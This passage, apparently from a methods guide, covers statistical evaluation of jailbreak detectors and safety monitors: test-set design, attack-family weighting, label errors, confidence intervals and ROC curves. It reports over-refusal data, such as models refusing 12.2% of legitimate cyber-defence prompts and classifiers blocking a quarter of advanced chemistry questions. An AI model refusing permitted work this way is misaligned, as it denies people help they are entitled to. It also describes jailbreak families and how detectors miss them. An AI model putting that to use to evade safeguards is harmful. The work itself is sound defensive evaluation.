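Automated judges can mark far too many responses as harmful. *Beyond AUROC* reviewed 40 responses that the judge from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, had marked as harmful, and found that only three gave help that someone could act on. The paper therefore describes its TPR as the share of attack prompts detected and makes no claim about how much harm the detectors would prevent.

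### Which benign requests to test

Public benign data comes in several kinds, and each answers a different question about false alarms.

| Kind | Examples | What the FPR estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Curated instructions | Dolly, AlpacaEval | False alarms on clean, well-formed tasks |
| Real user prompts | WildChat, ToxicChat | False alarms in everyday use |
| Hard negatives | OR-Bench, XSTest | False alarms on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
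| Specialist questions | Chemistry exams, cyber-defence prompts | False alarms for people who work in a sensitive field |

Curated instructions are usually too easy as benign examples. In a separate test of ordinary content moderation, Waibl and colleagues included 300 plainly harmless requests, and 19 of the 24 systems flagged fewer than 1% of them. GPT-5.2 flagged 0.3% of these requests, compared with 7.8% of harmless requests in jailbreak form. A threshold set on curated prompts also tends to flag more real users than the operator intended, as *Beyond AUROC* found with Dolly.

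Real prompts are better for estimating everyday false alarms because they include typing errors, half-finished thoughts, odd role-play and pasted documents. They also include some attacks, which the evaluator has to remove first. WildChat's prompts come from ChatGPT users, who may not ask for the same things as users of a coding assistant or a medical service, so an operator with its own logs should sample from those. Sharma and colleagues used 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai.

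Hard negatives are useful for comparing detectors and finding the topics where they fail. But researchers select or write them to provoke false alarms, so an FPR of 10% on OR-Bench doesn't mean that a tenth of users will have a request blocked.

Pooling these sources produces an FPR that depends on the mix the tester chooses and doesn't represent any real deployment's traffic. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of hard negatives. Its pooled FPR is 10% if hard negatives make up half the set, 2.1% if they make up a tenth, and 0.3% if they make up a hundredth.

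*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, pooled prompts from AlpacaEval and XSTest into one benign set of 450 and chose thresholds that flagged a fixed share of it. At 5%, the threshold flags 22 or 23 prompts. If these were all hard negatives, the FPR on ordinary requests would be far below 5%. The threshold would then be stricter than necessary and miss attacks that the detector could have caught at an acceptable FPR on ordinary requests.

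Pooling can also hide that the ranking of detectors reverses between sets. Waibl and colleagues measured FPR on three sets of benign requests in jailbreak form. On their own set, GPT-5.2 flagged 7.8% and Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, flagged 40.7%. On WildJailbreak, a public set, GPT-5.2 flagged 32.4% and Ministral 11.9%. An operator would choose differently depending on which set better resembled its traffic.

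The averaging method also affects the overall FPR. The mean of GPT-5.2's three FPRs is 15.9%, but pooling all 1,945 prompts gives 10.3%. Of those prompts, 836 are versions of a single harmless sentence.

Sharma and colleagues set a separate false-alarm limit for each data source when they tuned their classifiers. The false-alarm rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, and it could be at most 5% on single-turn WildChat prompts. Separate limits mean that good performance on easy prompts can't make up for bad performance on hard ones.

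### False alarms on specialist questions

The same paper shows that an overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between kinds of benign material. Sharma and colleagues trained these classifiers to block only content related to chemical weapons, then ran them on four kinds of benign material.

| Benign material | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more refusals than without classifiers |
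| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 1.50% |
| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% blocked, beyond those the model itself refused |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science exam | 26.05% |

The team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to search WildChat for chemistry conversations and kept only those it was at least 99% confident about. The model refused 3.6% of them without any classifier, so the classifiers almost doubled the number of refusals. The two exam figures show that false alarms increase as the chemistry becomes more advanced. A detector that seems nearly free of false alarms in everyday use flagged about one in four graduate-level questions.

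The 26.05% is more a warning about advanced chemistry than an estimate of how often a working chemist would be interrupted, because few chemists ask chatbots exam questions like those in GPQA. The problem would barely affect the overall FPR, though. If one request in a thousand resembled a GPQA chemistry question, false alarms at this rate would add only 0.026 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the high false-alarm rate to the classifier's limited understanding of technical material. As evidence, they found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both exams. However, they held the detection rate at 20% for that comparison, far below what an operator would need, and the improvement might be smaller at a detection rate high enough to be useful.

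Security work raises the same difficulty, because defenders and attackers discuss the same tools. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

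The models refused 43.8% of prompts about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. Words such as "exploit" and "payload" raised the refusal rate from 11.2% to 30.5%. The models also refused students more often when they said they had permission (21.8%) than when they didn't mention it (11.6%). A test set of hard negatives for security should therefore include requests that claim authorisation.

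The 12.2% counts refusals by the models themselves. The study didn't test a separate detector, so this isn't a detector's FPR. The researchers also defined refusal broadly, using text patterns to count outright refusals, polite deflections and vague answers together. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale's website, calls the 12.2% "outright refusal", which doesn't match the paper's method. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The prompts are still useful, because anyone can run a detector on this kind of material and measure its FPR directly.

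A more basic problem is that Campbell and colleagues label the prompts legitimate because they know who sent them. An attacker could ask the same question about how a piece of malware survives a reboot, and a detector that reads only the text would give both prompts the same score. No improvement to such a detector could remove those false alarms without also letting the attacker through. To tell the two apart, the operator would need information from outside the prompt, such as proof that the user works in security.

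### Which attacks to include

Attack collections tend to contain more of the attacks that are easy to produce. The harmful jailbreaks in BELLS include 3,557 that wrap the request in a story or role, 548 that alter its spelling or encoding, and 60 that an attacking language model refined by trial and error. If every prompt counts equally, a detector that missed all 60 would lose only 1.4 percentage points of TPR. To compensate, Mariaccia and colleagues raised that group's weight to 11%, so 11% of the score depends on just 60 prompts.

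Giving every family the same weight also has a problem, because the result depends on where one family ends and the next begins. *Beyond AUROC* covers twelve families, with between 19 and 500 prompts each. Three of the twelve use the same persuasion technique and differ only in which language model wrote the prompts, so persuasion makes up a quarter of an equal-weight average. Reporting every family separately avoids both problems and lets readers apply their own weights.

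An attack family also needs varied requests, because otherwise a detector's result might reflect the topic rather than the attack. *Beyond AUROC* used a family from an earlier release in which all the prompts contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in a string of text added at the end. To separate the effects of topic and attack, the researchers built a second version with 850 different requests. On Llama 3, one detector caught 0.2% of the original prompts and 0.7% of the new ones, so the attack was responsible for the misses. The same detector caught 96.9% of the 850 requests without the added string. Testing the same requests with and without the attack is an easy way to find out how much of the failure the attack causes.

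Near-duplicates make a test set look larger than it is. One of the sets in BELLS-O contains 8,233 attack prompts built from ten harmful requests. Duplicates do more damage when copies of one prompt appear in both the training and test data, because the detector can then score well by matching training examples. *Beyond AUROC* removed duplicates within each benign set and overlaps between the calibration and evaluation sets. For attacks, the tester should keep all versions of a request in the same set, either training or test.

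To test how a detector handles a new type of attack, the tester has to withhold whole families of attacks from training, since removing duplicates doesn't show this. In *BELLS*, the framework from which the later benchmarks grew, Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024) proposed separate tests for established failures and for ones a safeguard's developers have never encountered. Sharma and colleagues withheld techniques from training in this way for the 5,681 attempts in their automated test.

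Whether an attack family is new to a detector depends on what the detector reads. In Anthropic's test, output classifiers performed better on the withheld attacks than on familiar ones. The withheld techniques changed the prompts, which an output classifier never receives, so the answers weren't necessarily unfamiliar. The researchers also suspected that some of these jailbreaks made the model's answers worse, and that the resulting odd text was easier to flag. A fair test of an output classifier would need unfamiliar kinds of answers.

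Synthetic attacks can also favour detectors related to the model that wrote them. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful requests and beat every other system by a wide margin. A modified Mistral model had written 380 of the 1,100 harmful examples. After Waibl and colleagues had another model paraphrase those 380, the Mistral detector's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Since only those examples changed, the three-point drop means that the detector stopped detecting roughly 9% of them.

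The remaining decision is whether to keep attacks that fail even on a model without refusal training. Sharma and colleagues discarded them. This choice can change the measured TPR substantially. Suppose 16% of the attempts work on such a model, as in their red-team sample, and a detector catches every failed attempt but only half of the working ones. Its TPR is 92% on all attempts and 50% on those that could do harm.

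Waibl and colleagues chose the opposite policy. They argue that a detector should block anything that could be dangerous, without having to predict whether a jailbreak will succeed on a given model. This policy is also practical because a coded request that confuses today's model may work on next year's.

Both arguments are sound, but they rest on different definitions of a positive. If the detector should flag harmful requests, a failed attempt still counts as a positive because it asks for harmful help. If the goal is to estimate how much harm gets through, failed attempts only inflate the TPR. A tester with an unrestricted model can report the TPR on all attempts and the TPR on working attacks, and name the model used as the filter. If only one is possible, an operator worried about catastrophic misuse should choose the TPR on working attacks.

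### How label errors limit the measurement

At a strict false-positive budget, a few wrong labels can outweigh the detector's real errors. If 0.1% of a "benign" sample is in fact harmful, a perfect detector flags exactly those items and appears to have an FPR of 0.1%. In general, with e for the share of the benign sample that is really harmful:

apparent FPR = (1 − e) · FPR + e · TPR

The second term grows with the TPR, so label errors count most against the detectors that catch the most attacks. The table applies the formula to three invented detectors, with e set to 0.1%.

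| Detector | TPR | True FPR | Apparent FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.10% |
| A | 95% | 0.05% | 0.145% |
| B | 50% | 0.08% | 0.13% |

Detector A has a higher true detection rate and a lower true false-positive rate (FPR) than detector B, but B appears to have the lower FPR. An operator with an FPR limit of 0.1% would reject both detectors based on their apparent FPRs, even though their true FPRs meet the limit.

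Labeling can easily produce error rates this high. *Beyond AUROC* used an automatic process to label benign WildChat prompts, and one mistake in a thousand would be very good for such a process. Mariaccia and colleagues labeled their prompts with GPT-4 and checked the borderline and harmful ones by hand, so the benign prompts, which alone determine the FPR, got the least scrutiny. They also acknowledge that GPT-4 may have had a slight advantage when they tested it as a detector, because it had helped label the prompts.

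The tester only has to check the labels of flagged prompts. On 100,000 supposedly benign prompts, detector A would raise about 145 flags, of which 95 would be label errors and 50 real false alarms. Reading those 145 prompts is enough to recover the true FPR of 0.05%. In a comparison, the reviewer has to read the prompts flagged by every detector, without knowing which detector flagged them. Mixing in some unflagged prompts also helps, because a reviewer who knows that every prompt was flagged may start to agree with the detector. Hard negatives are especially vulnerable to this bias because they are designed to look harmful.

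Mislabeled prompts in the attack set limit the TPR that an accurate detector can reach. If 2% of the "attacks" are harmless, a detector that makes no mistakes flags only 98% of the set and cannot meet a 99% requirement. Automatic rewriting often causes such errors because a request can lose its meaning when it is translated or disguised. To check for this, Sharma and colleagues compared the answer to each rewritten prompt with the answer to the original question, and dropped the prompt if the two answers had too little in common. Waibl and colleagues excluded 74 translations that still failed their quality check after five attempts.

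Some requests have no correct label because informed people disagree about them. BELLS puts these in a borderline category that it leaves out of the score, and it counts a prompt as harmful only if its reviewers agree unanimously. Reporting the flag rate on borderline requests separately shows how cautious a detector is without treating either flagging or allowing them as an error.

When nobody has checked the benign labels, it is better not to publish an FPR. One collection in BELLS-O contains jailbreaks gathered from the internet alongside prompts that its creators called "regular". Waibl and colleagues couldn't confirm that the regular prompts were harmless, so they used only the jailbreaks and reported a detection rate but no FPR.

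## How many examples the measurement needs

Even with perfect labels, the measured rates would vary somewhat from one sample of requests to another. A test estimates the FPR only from benign prompts and the TPR only from attacks, so a set of 50,000 benign prompts and 60 attacks gives a precise FPR but an imprecise TPR.

One false alarm among 1,000 benign prompts gives a measured FPR of 0.1%, the smallest nonzero rate that 1,000 prompts can give. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), which re-examines published intrusion detectors, warns that this minimum of 1/n, where n is the number of benign examples, is a counting increment and not a confidence limit. The true FPR could plausibly be five times as high as the measured one.

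### Exact intervals and the rule of three

The standard way to calculate the plausible range is the exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose a detector flags x of n independent benign items. The upper limit of the 95% interval is the FPR at which x or fewer false alarms would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the FPR at which x or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. As an equation, the upper limit p solves:

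Σ (from j = 0 to x) C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025

For one false alarm in 1,000, the interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. The more familiar method, the measured rate plus or minus two standard errors, gives −0.1% to 0.3%, which includes impossible negative rates and has an upper end that is far too low.

The precision of a measured false-positive rate (FPR) depends more on the number of false alarms than on the number of benign items. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives a planning rule for security classifiers at Cisco. Measuring an FPR of p to within a fraction r of its value takes about 4/(r²p) benign items. For an FPR of 0.1%, a 25% margin takes 64,000 items, or about 64 false alarms, and a 10% margin takes 400,000 items, or about 400 false alarms. In Berlin's test on credit-card fraud, the detector at its strictest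 setting flagged only 13 of 139,315 legitimate transactions, so the exact confidence interval for its FPR spanned a factor of three, from 0.005% to 0.016%.

With no false alarms at all, only the upper limit is of interest, so the whole 5% can go on that side. The limit is the FPR at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the "rule of three". It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and it is good even for small samples. For 60 trials without an error, *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) gives an exact limit of 4.87%, and the rule gives 3/60, or 5%.

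The same calculation works for missed attacks. The table lists the sample size needed for 95% confidence, given the number of errors (false alarms or misses) in the test.

| Errors in the test | Benign items for FPR ≤ 0.1% | Benign items for FPR ≤ 0.05% | Attacks for TPR ≥ 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5,990 | 299 |
| 1 | about 4,700 | about 9,500 | 473 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | about 12,600 | 628 |
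| 5 | about 10,500 | about 21,000 | 1,049 |

The tester has to choose a row in advance. If the tester adds items after each failure until the detector passes, the detector gets several chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

The test in the first row needs the fewest benign items, but a single false alarm fails the detector. A detector with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm on 2,995 items and failing. For that detector to pass about 80% of the time, the test needs about 19,400 benign items and an allowance of 12 false alarms.

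Attacks are usually scarcer than benign prompts, so the TPR is often measured less precisely than the FPR. A detector that must withstand 20 repeated tries needs a TPR of 99.7%, and demonstrating that rate takes 998 independent attacks without a miss. On Llama 2, one detector in *Beyond AUROC* caught 14 of the 19 prompts in the smallest attack family (74%, with an exact interval from 49% to 91%). Even if it had caught all 19, the result would have supported only a TPR of at least 85%.

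### Telling two detectors apart

Choosing between detectors takes more data than checking one against a limit, because both measurements are uncertain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two language models. For detectors that always give the same item the same score, it reduces to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (V₁ + V₂ − 2C) / d²

Here d is the difference in rates that the test should detect, V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two detectors' results on single items, and C is the covariance between them. For a detector with an FPR of p, the variance is p(1 − p). The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of size d.

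Suppose the FPRs are 0.05% and 0.1%, and each detector runs on its own sample, so C is zero. The variances add up to about 0.0015 and d is 0.0005, so n is about 47,000 benign items per detector, or 94,000 in total. With samples of this size, the first detector would raise only about 24 false alarms and the second about 47.

Running both detectors on the same items halves the number of examples needed. The covariance between their results usually reduces it further, because detectors tend to make errors on the same prompts. A prompt that both flag doesn't help show which is better.

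| False alarms of the better detector that the other one also raises | Benign items needed, shared by both |
|---|---|
| Almost none | about 47,000 |
| Half | about 31,000 |
| All | about 16,000 |

In the last row, the detectors disagree on only about eight prompts, but that can be enough to show with an exact test that one is better. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. Six out of six disagreements would then favor the same detector 3% of the time. Five out of five would do so 6% of the time, which misses the usual 5% standard.

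Comparing TPRs takes fewer examples than comparing false-alarm rates because the differences of interest are larger. If each detector is tested on a separate sample of attacks, distinguishing a TPR of 95% from 97% takes about 1,500 attacks per detector, and distinguishing 99% from 99.5% takes about 4,700. Many published rankings are based on smaller differences and fewer attacks. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference and its standard error, which readers can't calculate from two separate scores.

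### The extra error from estimating the threshold

The calculations so far assume a threshold fixed before the test. More often, the tester picks it from a sample of benign scores, so it depends on the sample. With 200 benign prompts and a 5% limit on false alarms, the obvious choice is the 10th-highest score. The share of all benign traffic above that score will rarely be exactly 5%.

When the threshold is the m-th highest of n benign scores, how far the measured false-positive rate (FPR) can be from the true one doesn't depend on the detector. For each score, some share of all benign traffic scores higher. If no scores tie, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The m-th highest score has the m-th smallest share, which is the true FPR at that threshold. The true FPR therefore has a Beta(m, n − m + 1) distribution, with mean m/(n + 1).

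| Benign scores (n) | Budget | Rank of the threshold (m) | 95% range of the true FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 10th highest | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | highest | 0.0025% to 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10th highest | 0.048% to 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100th highest | 0.081% to 0.12% |

(The row for 10,000 matches figures in *FARE* (2026), which applies the formula to a detector for substituted image generators.)

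In the second row, a single prompt determines the threshold. The chance that the true FPR exceeds p is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which gives a 37% chance of exceeding the 0.1% budget and a 14% chance of exceeding twice the budget. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 calibration items are enough for most purposes. Its example uses an error rate of 10%, where 1,000 items usually keep the true rate between 8% and 12%, but that is far too few items to keep the true rate close to 0.1%.

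An error in the threshold also changes the TPR, sometimes drastically. For one attack family in *Beyond AUROC*, detection on Llama 2 rose from 11.4% to 100% as the measured FPR went from 5.4% to 7.6%. A threshold set on 200 prompts could easily produce either FPR, so two careful teams testing the same detector on the same attacks could report detection rates that far apart.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and set each threshold so that the FPR on the sample just met a 5% limit. The true FPR was below 5% in only about half of them. Cross-validation did no better. Their method raises the threshold to a higher-ranked score until the chance of exceeding the limit is small. By their formula, with 200 benign scores and a 5% limit, the threshold should be the fifth-highest score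 instead of the tenth, which keeps the chance of exceeding the limit under 5%. The average FPR is then 2.5%, half the limit, so the detector catches fewer attacks.

The method also needs a minimum number of benign examples, because if even the highest benign score doesn't give enough confidence as a threshold, no other score in the sample will. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) had 150 images of normal products and calculated that they could not support a claim of an FPR below 1.98%, and that a claim of 1% would take at least 299 images. For 0.1% the minimum is 2,995, the same as in the test without false alarms. With that many examples, the threshold has to be the highest score, and the average FPR is only a third of the 0.1% limit. With 100,000 benign scores, the threshold can safely be about the 84th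 highest, and the average FPR is 84% of the limit. A larger calibration set therefore improves the TPR as well as the certainty about the FPR.

These ranges assume that future traffic resembles the calibration sample, and a change of traffic can move the FPR much further.

### A thousand variants of one attack

All these formulas also assume independent items, which jailbreak collections rarely contain. *Beyond AUROC* tested a detector on Mistral with a family of 500 single-request prompts, keeping the prompts fixed and redrawing only the reference examples with which the detector compares each prompt. The share caught ranged from 0% to 100%. A tester who saw only a run in which the detector caught all 500 would conclude from the binomial formula that its TPR was at least 99.4%. But the 500 results move together, so they are closer to one independent test than to 500.

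A standard formula from survey sampling converts such a set into an equivalent number of independent items:

effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

Here k is the number of variants per family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. A thousand variants of one attack give about as much information as ten independent tests if ρ is 0.1, and two if it is 0.5. A thousand attacks split into 100 families of ten give about as much as 180 independent tests if ρ is 0.5. A tester who can add more attacks should therefore look for new families before writing more variants.

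Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages in his example. Accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to losing about nine-tenths of the questions.

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can handle this if it resamples whole families:

1. Draw families at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
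2. Take every prompt from each family drawn, and calculate the TPR with the same weighting as in the main result.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times or so, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the tester also estimated the threshold, each round should redraw the benign calibration items and set the threshold again.

The uncertainty interval can be much wider when it accounts for variation between attack families. On Llama 2, the main detector in *Beyond AUROC* caught between 3.4% and 96.3% of the prompts in each of the twelve families, with an average of 57%. Treating all 3,272 prompts as independent gives an interval of about 54% to 60%, while resampling the twelve family rates gives roughly 40% to 73%. The narrow interval is right for someone who cares only about these twelve families, but the wide one better reflects the uncertainty for an operator who wants to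 know about attacks in general.

Even the wide interval is probably too narrow, because twelve families are few for a bootstrap and the three persuasion families are closely related. *Beyond AUROC* also warns that its intervals don't cover unseen strategies.

When many prompts share a request, the tester can resample by request instead. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) does this and reports a detection rate of 23.8% for one monitor, with an interval from 15.6% to 32.7%. About 95 independent attacks would give an interval of that width.

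Benign items come in clusters too, since one user may send hundreds of similar requests. *IDEA* (2026) tests a detector of hidden backdoors in agents that operate phone and computer apps. The FPR was between 0.6% and 0.8% against a target of 1%, but only 1,526 of the 6,255 benign test steps were distinct, and they came from 427 apps. When the researchers resampled whole apps, the upper limit on the FPR for one type of backdoor rose to 1.21%, above the target. For a chatbot, the natural unit to resample is the user or the conversation. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered and paired intervals from ordinary evaluation results.

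### Estimating misses in live traffic

An operator can also look for misses in its own traffic, which avoids the question of whether a test set resembles real attacks. Reviewers can measure precision by reading every flagged request. To measure the TPR, they also have to find the attacks that the detector missed, which are extremely rare among the requests it passed. If a million requests include 22 missed attacks, a random sample of 6,000 will contain 0.13 of them on average.

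Stratified sampling makes better use of the reviewers' time. The operator divides the unflagged requests into bands, or strata, by score, and reads a much larger share of those just below the threshold. It then scales up the count in each band:

estimated misses = Σ Nₕ · xₕ / nₕ

Here Nₕ is the number of requests in band h, nₕ is the number that reviewers read, and xₕ is the number of attacks among those read. In this invented example, the detector flags 600 of a million requests, and 90 of those 600 are attacks. Reviewers then read 6,000 unflagged requests.

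| Score | Requests | Read | Attacks found | Estimated misses | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 2,000 | 12 | 12 | exact |
| Middle | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 10 | 1 to 56 |
| Low | 977,400 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1,463 |

The estimate is 22 misses, which gives a TPR of 90/112, or about 80%. That figure is very uncertain because of the band in the last row. Reviewers found no attacks in 2,000 requests from that band, but by the rule of three, attacks could still make up 0.15% of it. Because the band is so large, that would mean 1,463 misses and a TPR below 6%. To limit the possible misses in that band to 100, reviewers would have to read about 29,300 requests and find no attacks.

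This method therefore gives a good estimate of the jailbreaks that score just below the threshold but a poor one of those that score far below it, and a successful jailbreak may well get a low score. A second detector of a different kind, such as an output classifier, can help. If it flags a few thousand of the low-scoring exchanges, the operator can put those in a separate band and read them all. The operator will find more misses, but attacks that both detectors miss will stay in the large band, so the operator should publish the upper limit on misses in that band next to the estimated TPR.

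### Extending the curve beyond the data

Measuring the TPR at a low FPR takes many benign items. When the sample is too small, the TPR can be estimated from a smooth curve fitted to the scores. The binormal model assumes that benign and attack scores both follow normal distributions, if necessary after rescaling. A logistic model assumes distributions with heavier tails. Both can fit most of the data well and still differ in the tail.

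Suppose benign scores really follow a logistic distribution, but the tester fits a normal one with the same median and the same 5% point.

| FPR by the fitted normal curve | True FPR |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.39% |
| 0.01% | 0.13% |

With 1,000 benign scores, the gap in the second row is the difference between about 10 and 15 false alarms, which chance could easily hide. At 0.1%, where the tester wants to use the curve, the true FPR is four times the fitted one. The fit also overstates the TPR. If attack scores are normal with the same spread as the fitted benign curve and a mean 4.5 standard deviations above the benign median, the fit predicts a TPR of 92% at an FPR of 0.1%, but the true TPR at that FPR is 74%.

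Real detectors can depart much further from the model. *Beyond AUROC* compared its results with a pair of normal curves of equal spread and the same AUC. For the family with an AUC of 0.942 on Llama 2, such curves imply that the detector catches about 72% of the attacks at an FPR of 5%, but it caught 11.4%. That family's scores were bunched tightly just below the threshold, unlike a normal curve with that spread. An FPR of 5% could be measured directly on the benign sample, so the model failed even where no extrapolation was needed.

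Benign traffic can also contain a small group with unusually high scores, such as questions from virologists. A curve fitted to the rest of the traffic won't show this group's effect, even in the region where the group causes most of the false alarms. Some detectors give many items the same top score, so no threshold can reach an FPR below a certain level. Berlin found that boosted trees, a common type of classifier, ran out of distinct scores at an FPR of about 0.1% on the fraud data. A fitted curve would show operating points below that level that nobody could select.

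Berlin's method extends its curve below the lowest FPR that the data support, so that every score has a value, but he notes that the added points are not new statistical evidence. Extrapolation is reasonable for this purpose and for planning the size of the next test. Before relying on a fit for anything else, a tester can leave out the highest 1% of benign scores, fit the curve to the rest and compare its predictions with the scores left out. Poor predictions are a good reason to discard the model, but accurate ones are weaker evidence for it because the check covers only FPRs that the sample could already measure.

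## Drawing the ROC curve and reading its corner

On an ordinary ROC plot, the points with false-alarm rates that an operator could accept lie very close to the left edge. To see them, the tester needs scores fine enough to separate the highest-scoring items and axes that enlarge the corner.

### Getting a score from every kind of detector

Saving a probe's weighted sum is safer than saving its squeezed score. In the single-precision arithmetic many systems use, sums of 20 and 40 both become exactly 1 after squeezing, so the detector's highest-scoring items would tie.

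A guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" needs a conversion. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, a paper on a safety classifier for Taiwanese users, take the probability p that the model gave to its first token:

score = p if the token is "unsafe", or 1 − p if it is "safe"

In one test on harmful Taiwanese prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 56.4% at an FPR of 2.6%, but its verdicts alone aren't enough to determine what it would catch at an FPR of 1%. If the operator can read both tokens' probabilities, log p("unsafe") − log p("safe") is a slightly better score, because it avoids rounding near 0 and 1 and doesn't count the probability of every other possible token toward "unsafe".

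Other detectors need other conversions.

| What the detector produces | Score to record |
|---|---|
| A probability for each category of harm | The highest among the categories that count as attacks |
| A yes or no from a support vector machine | The distance from the machine's boundary, positive on the attack side |
| Refusals across altered copies of the prompt | The share of copies refused |
| A verdict with a stated confidence c | c if the verdict is "jailbreak", 1 − c if it is "benign" |

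Commercial moderation services typically belong in the first row. OpenAI's and Google's services return probabilities across several harm categories, according to the moderation benchmark *CircleGuardBench*. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a detector that belongs in the second row. They trained a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups, on the guarded model's probabilities for the first five tokens of its answer. They define its output as 0 or 1, but using the distance from the boundary as the score would give a full curve.

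The third row produces few distinct scores. With ten altered copies, the share refused can take only eleven values. The last row is easy to get wrong. If a model is 95% sure a prompt is benign, the prompt's score should be 0.05. A tester who sorts by confidence alone will rank the most obviously harmless prompts beside the most obvious attacks.

### From scores to a plot

1. Sort all the items by score, with the highest first.
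2. Go down the list one distinct score at a time, adding every item with that score at once.
3. After each step, record the FPR and the miss rate, which is 1 − TPR.
4. Plot the FPR on a logarithmic horizontal axis and the miss rate on a logarithmic vertical one.
5. Mark the operating points that the company would use. A cascade with a lower and an upper threshold has two.

The second step matters because no threshold can separate tied items. Suppose ten attacks and ten benign prompts share the top score. Software that lists the attacks first will draw a point with ten attacks caught and no false alarms, although a threshold can only flag all twenty or none. On the ordinary plot, a straight diagonal line across the tied block gives the same area as Hanley and McNeil's rule of counting each tie as half, but no threshold produces the points between the line's ends.

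Carlini and colleagues recommended logarithmic axes for membership inference, and the same reasoning applies here. Raising the FPR from 0.1% to 1% interrupts ten times as many users, but on a linear axis the change covers less than a hundredth of the width. On a logarithmic axis, it takes up as much room as the change from 1% to 10%. Plotting the miss rate on a logarithmic vertical axis similarly spreads out the high detection rates. Raising the TPR from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the misses but lifts the curve on a linear plot by only 4% of the plot's height.

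The best performance is now in the lower left corner. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so if a threshold produces no false alarms, the tester should plot it at the upper confidence limit of its FPR, with an arrow pointing left. The curve should end at the lowest nonzero FPR measured.

HiveTrace, which runs a leaderboard of guard models, also plots the miss rate against the FPR, but with one point per model, averaged over several datasets. If one model misses fewer attacks and another raises fewer false alarms, a reader can't tell from their two points which would catch more attacks at the same FPR.

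### Two detectors with the same AUC

The binormal model shows how much a single area can conceal. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attack scores follow one with mean μ and standard deviation s. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, a threshold t gives an FPR of Φ(−t) and a TPR of Φ((μ − t)/s). Eliminating t gives the whole curve:

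TPR = Φ(a + b · Φ⁻¹(FPR)), where a = μ/s and b = 1/s

A random attack's score minus a random benign item's score has mean μ and variance 1 + s². The chance that this difference is positive is the AUC:

AUC = Φ(μ/√(1 + s²)) = Φ(a/√(1 + b²))

Detector A has a = 2.326 and b = 1, so its attack scores have a mean of 2.326 and the same spread as its benign scores. Detector B has a = 1.839 and b = 0.5, so its attack scores have a higher mean, 3.678, but are twice as spread out as its benign scores. Both detectors have an AUC of 0.95.

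| FPR | TPR of A | TPR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 62% |
| 1% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 20% | 93% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% | 97% |

At an FPR of 1%, B catches 50% more attacks than A. But at a TPR of 95%, A flags 25% of benign requests and B flags 35%, so an operator who requires that TPR would prefer A. Which detector ranks higher therefore depends on whether the operator fixes the FPR or the TPR.

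The reversal comes from the spread of the attack scores. Many of B's attacks score far above any benign request, so a very high threshold still catches them. But 3.3% of B's attacks score below the average benign request, compared with 1.0% of A's. Catching B's low-scoring attacks means flagging a large part of the benign traffic.

The difference is easy to see on logarithmic axes. In this plot, each letter is at the nearest grid point, and an asterisk marks a point that the detectors share.

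```
Miss rate
100%     A     A     .     .     .     .     .     .
 71%     .     .     A     A     .     .     .     .
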